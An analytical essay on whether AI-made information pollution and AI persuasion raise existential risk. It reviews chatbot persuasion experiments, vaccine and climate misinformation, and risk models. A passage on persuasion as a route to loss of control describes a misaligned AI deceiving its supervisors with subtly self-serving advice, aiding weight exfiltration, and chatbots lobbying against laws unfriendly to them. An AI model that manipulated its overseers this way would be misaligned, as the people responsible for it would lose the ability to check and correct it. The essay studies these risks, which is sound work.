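Tuning mattered more than compute. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points, while a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 by the study's trend line. The researchers also built a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, as good as the older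 and much larger GPT-4o.

Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point, which supports the sceptics' doubts about targeted messages. Supplying a lot of information worked best. A model instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one instructed only to be as persuasive as it could, and was also more persuasive than models that relied on stories or moral appeals.

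Across all conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive set-ups. The newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimates that a system built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

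But false claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers instructed a model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. This is the closest link between persuasion and information pollution in the literature, because nobody has to intend to deceive. A campaign that tunes a chatbot to persuade will probably also make it say more false things, which its listeners may repeat.

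The same study found that conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from interaction or tailoring. The newer study is far larger than most in the field, so its result on conversation probably deserves more weight.

### Voters

Real elections are a harder test because many people already have firm views about the candidates. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either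 direction* (2026). The health site The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, and that the pro-Harris effect was about four times that of adverts tested during the two previous elections.

The team ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. Opposition voters there shifted by around ten points, according to Particle News' *Peer-reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that effects also reached double figures in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Perhaps chatbots persuade more when people haven't already heard every argument, as most Americans had about Trump. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots were mostly accurate, but those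 promoting right-leaning candidates made more false claims.

David Rand, one of the senior authors, told Scientific American that a couple of points is "not a huge effect", though larger than adverts usually have. That comparison may overstate chatbots' advantage, because an advert takes seconds to watch and a conversation takes minutes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot and a video of a human advocate for immigration were about equally persuasive in an experiment with 5,198 people.

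### Debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against people who persuade for a living or for sport, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included the top performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but neither they nor any of the other human persuaders beat the AI.

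The table gives the average change in opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
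| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written instead. They made more factual claims afterwards, but any improvement in persuasiveness was too small to be statistically clear.

The AI won mainly because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiments show little sign that the AI had special insight into its listeners, rather than wide knowledge and the speed to use it. Chatbots have had that speed for years, and there is a limit to how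 fast people can read, which suggests that this advantage can't grow forever.

Listeners were bad at noticing errors. They were about as likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when few of the partner's claims were false as when many were. This is worrying, and it applies to human persuaders too.

In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI raised them by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had any detectable effect on what people gave.

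Most of the effect on political opinion also wore off. The team contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their one conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to about zero.

These results give Steinhardt's argument mixed support. They confirm that AI is now more persuasive than humans in text, and that deliberate tuning can make it even more so. But they don't show persuasiveness rising rapidly with general capability. The team found no meaningful difference between its three experiments on opinion, which ran over several months, although it didn't design them to measure a trend.

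It is also doubtful whether all of this counts as losing control over one's beliefs. Someone who changes her mind because a chatbot gave her good evidence has arguably gained some control. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, warns that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, since people can mislead by selecting true facts. A change of opinion measured in one of these experiments could result from either kind of persuasion.

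### Outside the laboratory

Most people don't spend fifteen minutes arguing with an AI about housing policy unless they are paid to. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study describes this as a critical bottleneck, because long conversations full of information are the most persuasive kind and probably the hardest to get people to have.

As an invented example, suppose a campaign persuades 1 voter in 100 to talk to its chatbot, which shifts each one's opinion by 13 points. The electorate's average opinion then moves by 0.13 points that day, and by about 0.02 points if the effect fades as it did in the experiment. If half the electorate instead uses an everyday assistant that shifts each person by only 2 points, the average moves by 1 point. A slight lean in a popular assistant could therefore change average opinion more than a far more persuasive campaign chatbot that few people use.

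Other features of the experiments make their results hard to apply to real life. Participants in the voter study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In politics, rival messages compete for attention, and people can stop listening. They may also distrust the messenger. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the views of mainstream economists and was less persuasive when participants thought it was politically biased.

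Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults who could sign real petitions or donate money. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, those experiments showed that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act politically. In the charity experiment, donors were instead told what their own money would achieve.

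Some of these problems could mean that the experiments understate the real effect. A laboratory conversation happens once, but people talk to the same assistant for months, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. People may also trust an assistant that has been useful to them more than they trust a stranger in an experiment. On the present evidence, the worry about everyday assistants seems better founded than the worry about large numbers of campaign bots, but no one has yet run the experiment that would settle the question.

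### Persuasion as a route to loss of control

Some AI safety researchers worried about AI persuasion long before chatbots were good at it. In his 2020 essay *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that AI could do irreversible damage through persuasion before anyone built a system with goals of its own. His examples were chatbots, news feeds and software that works out which message suits which audience. If such tools spread ideologies faster and made them harder to dislodge, people trying to make AI safe could lose their chance to influence events.

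Kokotajlo has also described how chatbots might affect politics without anyone planning it. Companies train their products on what users reward. Users might reward a chatbot that talks movingly about its feelings, pleads for moral status and denounces laws that sound unfriendly to chatbots. If so, training would produce more chatbots like that, and they would affect politics whether or not they had feelings.

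Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that persuasive AI might pose risks somewhat distinct from the usual scenario, in which a misaligned system seeks power. Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, was unsure whether to classify the problem as a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of alignment, or just part of how the world changes. She came to think that the bigger danger might arise after developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense, so that systems did what their users asked, but people could still use them to argue themselves and one another into terrible ideas.

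A more direct route goes through the people who supervise AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* rejects the usual picture of an AI as a pushy salesman. Staff at an AI company would have excellent reasons to trust a system whose advice had been right thousands of times. The danger is that one piece of advice is subtly wrong, in a direction that suits the system, and nobody looks into it because checking takes time and the system is usually right. In her talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen likewise treats influence over people as a link in other threats, such as a model's weights leaking out of the company that holds them. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.)

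The experiments are only weak evidence about this route. People had trouble spotting false claims, which is relevant, but they were members of the public chatting for a few minutes with no fact-checker. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic, and a company's engineers can run tests and read the code. On the other hand, participants in the experiments could see that an argument was being made, while an engineer who accepts a routine report may not realise that there is anything to dispute.

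### Objections to the link

Bulk slop and skilled manipulation may have little in common beyond the label "bad information". Slop is addressed to nobody in particular, while the persuasive systems in the experiments answer one person's objections at length. Search engines could filter out every junk site without making a manipulative assistant less effective, and a developer could fix its assistant without removing any junk. Both problems do expose people to more claims than they can check. That supports some shared research on how people cope with volume, but it is far from enough to show that slop develops into manipulation.

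An AI could also take over without influencing public opinion, by breaking into computers, stealing money or misleading its supervisors. If somebody solved the problem of AI persuasion and changed nothing else, most catastrophe scenarios involving hacking or weapons could still happen. Those that depend on fooling supervisors could not, but cleaning up the public web would do little to prevent them. Any argument linking information pollution to existential risk therefore has to be less direct, based on how pollution affects society's ability to respond.

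A more hopeful objection is that better AI may also make it easier to check claims. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, researchers had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a model that used facts to argue against it. People became less confident in the belief, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described the model as an AI or as a human expert. If everyone has an assistant like that, false claims may do less harm in ten years than they do now. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study offers some support, since larger models made fewer errors when the researchers tuned them all the same way.

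But commercial tuning can undo that gain. In the same study, GPT-4.5 made more false claims than the much older GPT-3.5. Other research shows that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, so the effect depends heavily on who sets the instructions. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect well-calibrated AI to improve people's judgement but warn that badly aligned systems could erode their skills. Accurate assistants also wouldn't solve every problem of cognitive security, because fact-checking can't stop a product from using up people's attention or slowly changing what they value. The objection is therefore fairly strong against worries about false content, but weaker against Steinhardt.

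The last objection is to Steinhardt's remedy. He wants testers to build simulated people, software that chats with a model so that they can measure how it treats its users. Critics reply that software that simulates well how AI affects people would also be useful for influencing them. This has largely happened already. The reward model in the 2025 persuasion study predicted how conversations would change people's minds, and the researchers used it to make chatbots more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the 2026 study, doesn't allow most of the transcripts to be shared, partly because other people could use them to train persuasion models.

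Steinhardt accepts that this is an important side effect, but he argues that the simulators need only be realistic enough to bring out a model's short-term behaviour. An unscrupulous company could already optimise for short-term reactions by experimenting on its own users, so a simulator would give it little extra help. Testers would gain much more, because they have few users and need to compare models under the same conditions. To measure long-term effects, he would study real people, as economists did when they paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site.

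This answer is good for large companies but less reassuring about small groups, which also lack users to experiment on. The reward model brought a small open model up to the level of a much larger commercial one, and a public simulator could give the same help to anyone who downloaded it. Testers could reduce that risk by keeping their simulators private, but outsiders would then find it harder to check their results.

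## How bad information could raise the risk of a catastrophe

The term "risk factor" comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses it for something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. Its example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's future by itself but could push the countries involved into building or using weapons that do.

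The third premise of the case for priority is that information pollution is a risk factor for catastrophe, mainly because it weakens society's response. A society that can't agree on basic facts may act too late against a deadly virus or an AI system that escapes control, even though a forged video can't create either. This weakness could stay hidden until an emergency, so the modest harm researchers have measured so far neither refutes the premise nor gives it much support.

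### From noticing a danger to checking compliance

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) lists four things a society must do to stop an attempted AI takeover: recognise the danger, agree that it must act, find a suitable strategy and coordinate to carry it out. Coordination requires both trust that others will comply and a way to check that they do, so it helps to count five steps. Suppose engineers at one company find that a new kind of AI system can sabotage its own safety tests, and companies in several countries are months away from building something similar.

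1. People notice the danger. The engineers' report has to reach someone who can act on it, and she has to pick it out from all the other warnings she gets. If 1 warning in 10 is genuine and cheap AI text triples the number of bogus ones, only 1 in 28 is genuine. A sensible official will then spend less time on each, even if the fakes never fool her.
2. They agree that it is real. The company could dismiss leaked test results as AI-made, and people who get their news from different places may never see the same evidence.
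3. They choose a remedy. Governments could order a pause, outside testing or a licensing scheme. Fake studies and machine-written letters to regulators would make it harder to tell which of these would work and which the public would accept.
4. They trust others to comply. A forged document might suggest that a rival country is secretly carrying on.
5. They check that the others do comply. Inspectors need evidence that all sides accept. Forgeries could make an honest country look like a cheat, and a real cheat could claim that the evidence against it was forged.

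The fourth step can fail even when nobody wants to cheat, because a small loss of trust can have a large effect. Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to hold back a dangerous system. Holding back is worth 4 to a government if the other does the same and 0 if it doesn't, while going ahead is worth 3 either way. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It makes sense for a government to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. If false reports of cheating lower both governments' estimates from 80% to 70%, both go ahead, although each would be better off if both held back.

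Pollution can probably do the most damage at the second step, because societies argue largely in public about whether a danger is real. The fifth step is better protected. Arms inspectors visit sites and take their own measurements, so they don't depend on information circulating online, although they still need politicians to believe their findings.

### Five versions of the argument

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues did a lot to establish the term "epistemic security" in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a 2020 report from researchers in Cambridge and at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They were concerned with a democracy's ability to make well-informed decisions in time, for instance during a pandemic. They saw four threats to it:

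- people have too little attention for all the information they receive
- some actors spread bad information, on purpose or by blundering
- groups close themselves off from outside evidence
- it gets harder to tell which sources deserve trust.

The shortage of attention would be a problem even if every claim were true, which fits the broad definition of pollution.

The idea has since spread well beyond that group. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes advances in AI as a risk to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Its 30 authors include Seger, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and several people who ran the large persuasion experiments, such as Kobi Hackenburg and David Rand.

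Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe in more detail how the information ecosystem could raise existential risk. In their account, the AI systems that choose what people see on social media make the public more polarised. Politicians then become less willing to compromise, and laws to deal with serious dangers don't pass. Misinformation also erodes trust in governments, so people ignore their instructions in an emergency. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect these effects to matter most for dangers where the public's behaviour affects the outcome, such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

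On misaligned AI, they write mainly about arms races, in which states or companies skip safety work to get ahead. They treat political gridlock as a general factor that affects every danger, so on their account it could still raise AI risk. But they develop the link between polluted information and misaligned AI, the risk that most worries many AI safety researchers, less fully than the rest of their argument. They also wrote before ChatGPT, mostly about recommendation systems rather than machine-written content, and they deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could help.

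In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller AI-related disruptions weaken the systems that society depends on, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. For instance, in a country where nobody believes official announcements any more, a cyberattack on banks that might otherwise have caused only a bad week might start a panic that spreads to food supplies and hospitals. She contrasts the accumulative hypothesis with the usual "decisive" picture of AI catastrophe, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden disaster that humanity can't undo.

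Kasirzadeh's account differs from the risk-factor argument, in which the main danger is something other than pollution, such as an engineered virus, and pollution gets in the way of the response. She treats the gradual weakening as a large part of the catastrophe itself, and the trigger could be fairly modest. But false content is only one item on her list of AI's social risks, alongside surveillance, discrimination, cyberattacks and others. She also leaves open how to work out the critical thresholds, so her hypothesis gives a reason to worry about erosion but doesn't show how much of it a society can take.

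Bales calls his version a polycrisis. He claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another worse, and that the combined harm could amount to an existential catastrophe. For example, if disinformation alone did 2 units of harm and cyberattacks alone did 3, the two together might do 9 instead of 5. He argues that this would happen mainly because some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. A "degraded epistemic environment" is one of four ways this could happen. The others are unrest caused by inequality, institutions exhausted by constant emergencies, and wealthy elites who don't act because they are shielded from the damage.

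Bales says he only wants to show that this is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely. He sets aside the benefits of AI because he is interested in the worst scenarios. He also concedes that some harms could reduce others, since a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation. As remedies, he suggests that efforts to limit the concentration of power might deserve particular attention, and then mentions society's ability to face challenges cooperatively. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument without making information pollution the top priority.

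In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that bad information could lead to catastrophe through mistakes by powerful people, even if society doesn't break down. Hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over, so he thinks the most likely cause of a takeover is an "unforced error", in which people who could have prevented it underestimated the risk. He writes that if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about takeover, his own probability of it "would more than halve". (Someone is well calibrated if the things she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) He thinks most of the risk of human extinction also comes from unforced errors.

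Of the five arguments, Finnveden's is the most directly connected to AI takeover and the only one that includes a number. But the number is his own judgement, and he doesn't derive it from a model or data.

### A model with invented numbers

The risk-factor argument can be written as a formula. The probability of catastrophe is h(1 − r), where h is the probability that a danger arises which would end in catastrophe if nobody dealt with it, and r is the probability that society deals with it in time.

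If, for example, h is 10% and r is 60%, the risk of catastrophe is 10% × 40%, or 4%. If polluted information lowers r to 50%, the risk rises to 5%, which is a quarter more than before. A one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing humanity's future would outweigh most problems that governments spend money on.

The five steps show how r could fall by that much. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have, all five succeed about 59% of the time. If each rate falls to 87%, all five succeed only 50% of the time. A three-point loss at one step would be hard to detect, but five such losses use up almost the whole margin in the example. This is probably the best argument for taking small amounts of damage seriously.

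However, the multiplication overstates the problem if society has more than one way to succeed. A regulator might act without public agreement, or a company might withdraw a system because its insurers object. With two independent routes that each work half the time, at least one works 75% of the time. Pollution would do the most harm if it made both routes fail in the same situations, for instance because the regulator and the insurers relied on the same bad advice.

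A published risk estimate may not be suitable as a value for h, because it may already allow for people's attempts to prevent the catastrophe. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century, and that figure does allow for such attempts, so it is an estimate of h(1 − r). If r were 60%, h would have to be 25% to produce it, and a fall in r to 50% would raise the risk from 10% to 12.5%.

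The rise in risk equals h multiplied by the fall in r. People disagree a lot about h, but a larger h makes every failure of response more dangerous, whether the cause is pollution, underfunded agencies or incompetence. The argument for working on pollution in particular depends on how much AI-made pollution lowers r. In the first example, a fall in r of 10 points raises the risk by 1 point, while a fall of 0.1 points raises it by only 0.01 points. Nobody has measured this effect, and there is no good evidence for choosing between these two figures. Pollution could even raise r if a series of embarrassing fakes led governments to build better ways to check evidence before a serious danger arose.

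A very small reduction in the probability of an enormous loss can have great expected value, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out, so even the smaller figure may be worth acting on. But this reasoning applies equally to everything else that might lower the same risk, including more safety researchers and better-funded regulators, so it can't show that pollution deserves the money more than they do.

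Bad information could raise h as well as lower r. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that talk of an AI arms race may help to start one, so false reports about a rival's progress could make a dangerous system more likely. The formula also leaves out the chance that a society recovers from a disaster it failed to prevent, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats as a separate stage. With a 50% chance of recovery, pollution in the first example would raise the risk from 2% to 2.5%. If pollution also cut the chance of recovery to 40%, the risk would rise from 2% to 3%.

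Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each stage in a path to catastrophe needs its own evidence, because evidence for one stage doesn't support the rest. That is a fair criticism of much writing on this subject, which often treats a survey about trust in the news as evidence for the whole chain. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) warns about the limits of "linear" models of AI risk and points out that their results depend on how the layers of protection relate to one another. The formula is therefore useful for finding out what people disagree about, but it would be a mistake to treat its output as a forecast.

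### Could bad conditions reinforce themselves?

Even a small fall in r might deserve early attention if it became permanent. Finnveden considers this path-dependence argument less solid than his claim that good judgement matters, but he gives several reasons to take it seriously. People who reason badly may also be bad at telling which methods and sources would help them reason better, so their reasoning doesn't improve. People with opposing politics may agree to adopt a new fact-finding method now, while each side can expect it to support them, but they will have a reason to reject it once it starts contradicting them. Reputation also takes years to build, so an institution that people will need to trust in ten years may have to start now.

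*AI for epistemics*, another essay from Forethought, uses cults as an example of bad conditions that sustain themselves. Cults often get members to cut off the friends and relatives who might correct them. The Church of Scientology treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy, so criticism strengthens belief. The essay's example of good conditions that sustain themselves is the Scientific Revolution, when better methods helped people find still better ones.

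AI could also create new feedback loops. Marchal and colleagues describe how one AI system might report a story, others might pick it up and spread it, and agents acting on it might even make it appear true, for example by making trades that move the market as a false forecast predicted. People who rely on AI to follow a complicated subject may also lose the knowledge they would need to notice its mistakes. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a possible "monoculture of advice", in which many people consult the same system. Each may decide better than before, but society loses some of the variety that lets one person catch another's error. The paper calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown".

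These loops would cause path dependence only if each round of damage to people's judgement led to at least as much damage in the next. Suppose each unit of damage leads to g more units in the next round, because people with worse judgement choose worse sources. If g is below 1, one unit grows to a total of 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) units, which is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when g is 0.9. The total damage is then larger than the initial damage, but the effects fade if somebody stops the source of the pollution. If g is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing without limit. Bales similarly says in a footnote that feedback loops are especially concerning if the intensification diminishes slowly, or not at all, with each cycle.

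Nobody knows what g is, and the attempts to model such loops don't help much yet. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe a loop between human thinking (H), the quality of data (Q) and the capability of AI models (M). People who hand more of their thinking to AI become worse at it, which lowers the quality of the data they produce, and models trained on that data improve less. With u as the share of thinking that people hand over, the version they simulate is:

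- dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + k₁
- dQ/dt = cH − dαuM + k₂
- dM/dt = eQ − fβαuM + k₃

The letters a to f, α and β are positive constants. The k terms represent outside help, such as education and careful selection of data.

In Wu and colleagues' model, outcomes worsen gradually as people hand over more of their thinking, although the paper reports that the system tips from joint improvement into decline once u passes a critical level. For any fixed u, the equations are linear. Setting all three rates to zero gives a single resting point for every u above zero, and a standard stability check shows that the system always returns to it. This resting point gets steadily worse as u rises, and the threshold in the paper's graph is only where the slope of a smooth curve changes most. More complicated links between the three quantities could produce a real tipping point, and Wu and colleagues say they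 haven't validated the model quantitatively. As the model stands, people could reverse the decline by lowering u again.

*AI for epistemics* acknowledges that some forces also push beliefs back towards the truth. An investor who trusts bad data loses money and looks for better data. A programmer whose chatbot gives wrong answers finds out when the code fails. These corrections depend on quick feedback, which people don't get on questions about rare disasters. A government that underestimates the risk of AI takeover may see nothing go wrong for years, and then have no chance to learn from its mistake.

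AI may make this difference larger. Finnveden notes that building new technology usually offers better feedback than forecasting or policy work. A commenter on *AI for epistemics* thinks the effect is already visible, because AI is improving quickly at mathematics and coding but helps much less with long-range strategy. If so, h could rise faster than r even on an internet with no junk content. Path dependence is therefore most plausible for the kind of judgement that matters most to existential risk, but junk content is only one possible cause, and perhaps not the main one.

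### Who decides, and why they get it wrong

A few hundred executives, engineers and officials may make the decisions about the most dangerous AI systems, but most versions of the argument treat society as if it made decisions as a whole. These people have internal test results, classified intelligence and expert advisers, and they don't learn what a new model can do from low-quality websites. Finnveden cares most about the judgement of leading AI companies and governments, while *AI for epistemics* leaves open whose judgement good outcomes would depend on.

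The strength of this objection depends on the danger. During a pandemic, millions of people have to decide whether to stay at home or accept a vaccine, so what the public believes directly affects how many die. An AI company, by contrast, can switch off a model without asking anyone. Public opinion still has some influence on AI risk, because officials have to win elections and voters may refuse to support a treaty if they think the danger is a hoax. Executives and officials can also be misled themselves, since they use search engines and chatbots too. But public belief affects AI risk less directly than it affects a pandemic. This weakens the case for taking the money from AI safety's budget, because the argument works best for dangers that other fields already deal with.

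Decision-makers can also make bad choices for reasons other than bad information. An executive may understand the risk and carry on because he expects a less careful rival to take his place if he stops. Finnveden accepts that races are an exception to his claim about unforced errors. If a government thinks losing to its rival would be nearly as bad as losing to AI, it may race even if its beliefs about both are accurate. Finnveden is fairly optimistic that countries would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the chance of AI takeover at 20% or more, but that would take diplomacy as well as better information.

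Motive and information are partly connected, though. Finnveden thinks people often choose the truth when someone presents it clearly, while confusing evidence lets them believe what suits them and still think of themselves as honest. An executive who wants to launch a product can find an article that says it is safe. Pollution would then matter because it gives people an excuse to act in their own interest. But people had plenty of excuses before generative AI, and they need only one, so the sceptics' point about demand applies here too.

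Finnveden's "more than halve" estimates how much the risk of takeover would fall if people judged that risk well, not how much it would fall if somebody removed the false articles. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% and good judgement would bring it down to 10%. Bad judgement then accounts for 10 percentage points. Some of that comes from wishful thinking, some from commercial pressure, and a lot from the difficulty of predicting technology that doesn't exist yet, which experts disagree about widely even when they have read the same papers. If AI-made pollution were responsible for a fiftieth of those 10 points, removing all of it would lower the risk by about 0.2 points. Finnveden's own proposals are mostly for AI that helps people forecast and reason, so someone who accepts his estimate could easily decide to fund that work and do nothing about the pollution.

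## Whether bad information has in fact blocked collective action

Past attempts at collective action offer some evidence of how much bad information weakens a society's response to danger. Conflicting interests, distrust and party loyalty can also weaken it, so their effects need to be separated from those of false or low-quality information. COVID-19 vaccination and climate policy are the best-studied examples, though AI-made content played almost no part in either. AI policy in 2025 and 2026 is a more direct test, and so is the AI safety field's own experience with machine-written papers and posts.

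### COVID-19 vaccination

Researchers can isolate the effect of false claims about vaccines fairly well, because they can show the claims to people chosen at random. *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment of this kind with about 4,000 adults in Britain and 4,000 in the United States. It took place in September 2020, before either country had approved a vaccine. Most participants saw five social media posts containing misinformation about the vaccine, and the rest saw accurate posts. Compared with the accurate posts, the misinformation lowered the share of people who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 points in the United States.

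Participants were randomly assigned to see different posts, so party loyalty and distrust can't explain the difference. A six-point fall could matter a lot in an epidemic, where a small change in uptake can determine whether an outbreak dies out. But the fall includes participants who moved from "definitely" to "leaning towards yes", many of whom presumably got vaccinated in the end. The experiment also measured intentions immediately after people saw the posts, before the vaccine was available.

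The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reviews this trial and several others and concludes that the average effect on intentions is small. In one of the other experiments, false information about COVID-19 slightly reduced people's intention to get vaccinated but didn't change their other intentions. The statement also describes a study of American counties, where the amount of vaccine misinformation that Twitter users shared predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy two to six days later. This suggests that misinformation affects hesitancy, but people who are becoming hesitant may also share more misinformation.

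These experiments can't show how many people come across such posts in ordinary life. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, tried to find out by combining how persuasive a story is with how many people see it. They worked in four stages:

1. They measured how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Their experiments had 18,725 participants in total.
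2. They asked a separate group to rate the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning.
3. From these results they predicted the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that people shared on Facebook from January to March 2021.
4. They weighted each link's predicted effect by its number of views among Facebook's roughly 233 million American users.

Seeing false claims reduced people's intentions to get a COVID vaccine by about 1.5 percentage points. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, or 0.3%, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. That is about one view for every 27 users, so the flagged links lowered intentions by only 0.05 percentage points on average across all users.

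Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine were less persuasive than flagged stories, but people viewed them hundreds of millions of times. So they lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much as flagged stories did. The best-known example was an accurate *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, and it had over six times as many views as all the flagged stories combined.

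In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen roughly estimates that 3 million more people might have been vaccinated if they hadn't seen the unflagged stories. If an equal drop in intention to vaccinate had the same effect on behaviour, flagged falsehoods would account for only about 65,000 people going unvaccinated. Both figures add up many small effects on stated intentions, and the effects on actual vaccination may not add up the same way.

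The low number of views doesn't show that outright lies are harmless. Facebook limited the spread of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so the number may partly reflect successful moderation. The study also covered only links, so it missed most of what people said in videos, memes and private groups. But these limitations probably don't explain a 46-fold difference.

The *Tribune* story makes this a case of information pollution under the broad definition, because an accurate headline can leave millions of people with a badly wrong idea of a risk. In that case, the damage came from a real event, a human journalist and a newspaper with a huge audience, and generative AI doesn't make any of those easier to get. AI would have made things worse mainly by bringing such stories to more people, for instance through a chatbot that repeated the headline to anyone who asked about side effects.

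Three million is also a small share of the tens of millions of American adults who were still unvaccinated at the end of 2021. Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to have had a vaccine, and party loyalty and distrust of health authorities probably explain more of the refusal than anything Allen and colleagues measured on Facebook. These causes overlap with bad information, because people learn what their side thinks from politicians and favourite presenters, some of whom said false things about vaccines. Most adults still got vaccinated, so bad information weakened this collective response but did not come close to blocking it.

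### Climate policy

Climate policy is the clearest example of deliberate information pollution. During the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal, car and other companies, told politicians and journalists that climate science was too uncertain to act on. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote that the basic science of greenhouse warming was well established. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a public relations plan and defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens to recognise "uncertainties" in climate science.

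The campaign targeted the second of the five steps of collective response, agreement that the danger is real. It could succeed without convincing anyone that the climate was safe, because politicians who wanted to wait had a respectable excuse as long as the public thought scientists were still arguing.

It is much harder to say how much delay this caused. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits on developing countries. Senators who fully accepted the science voted for the resolution. When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in a 2001 letter, he gave the same two reasons, cost and the exemption of countries such as China and India. But he also cited incomplete scientific knowledge in that letter as a reason not to regulate carbon dioxide from power stations.

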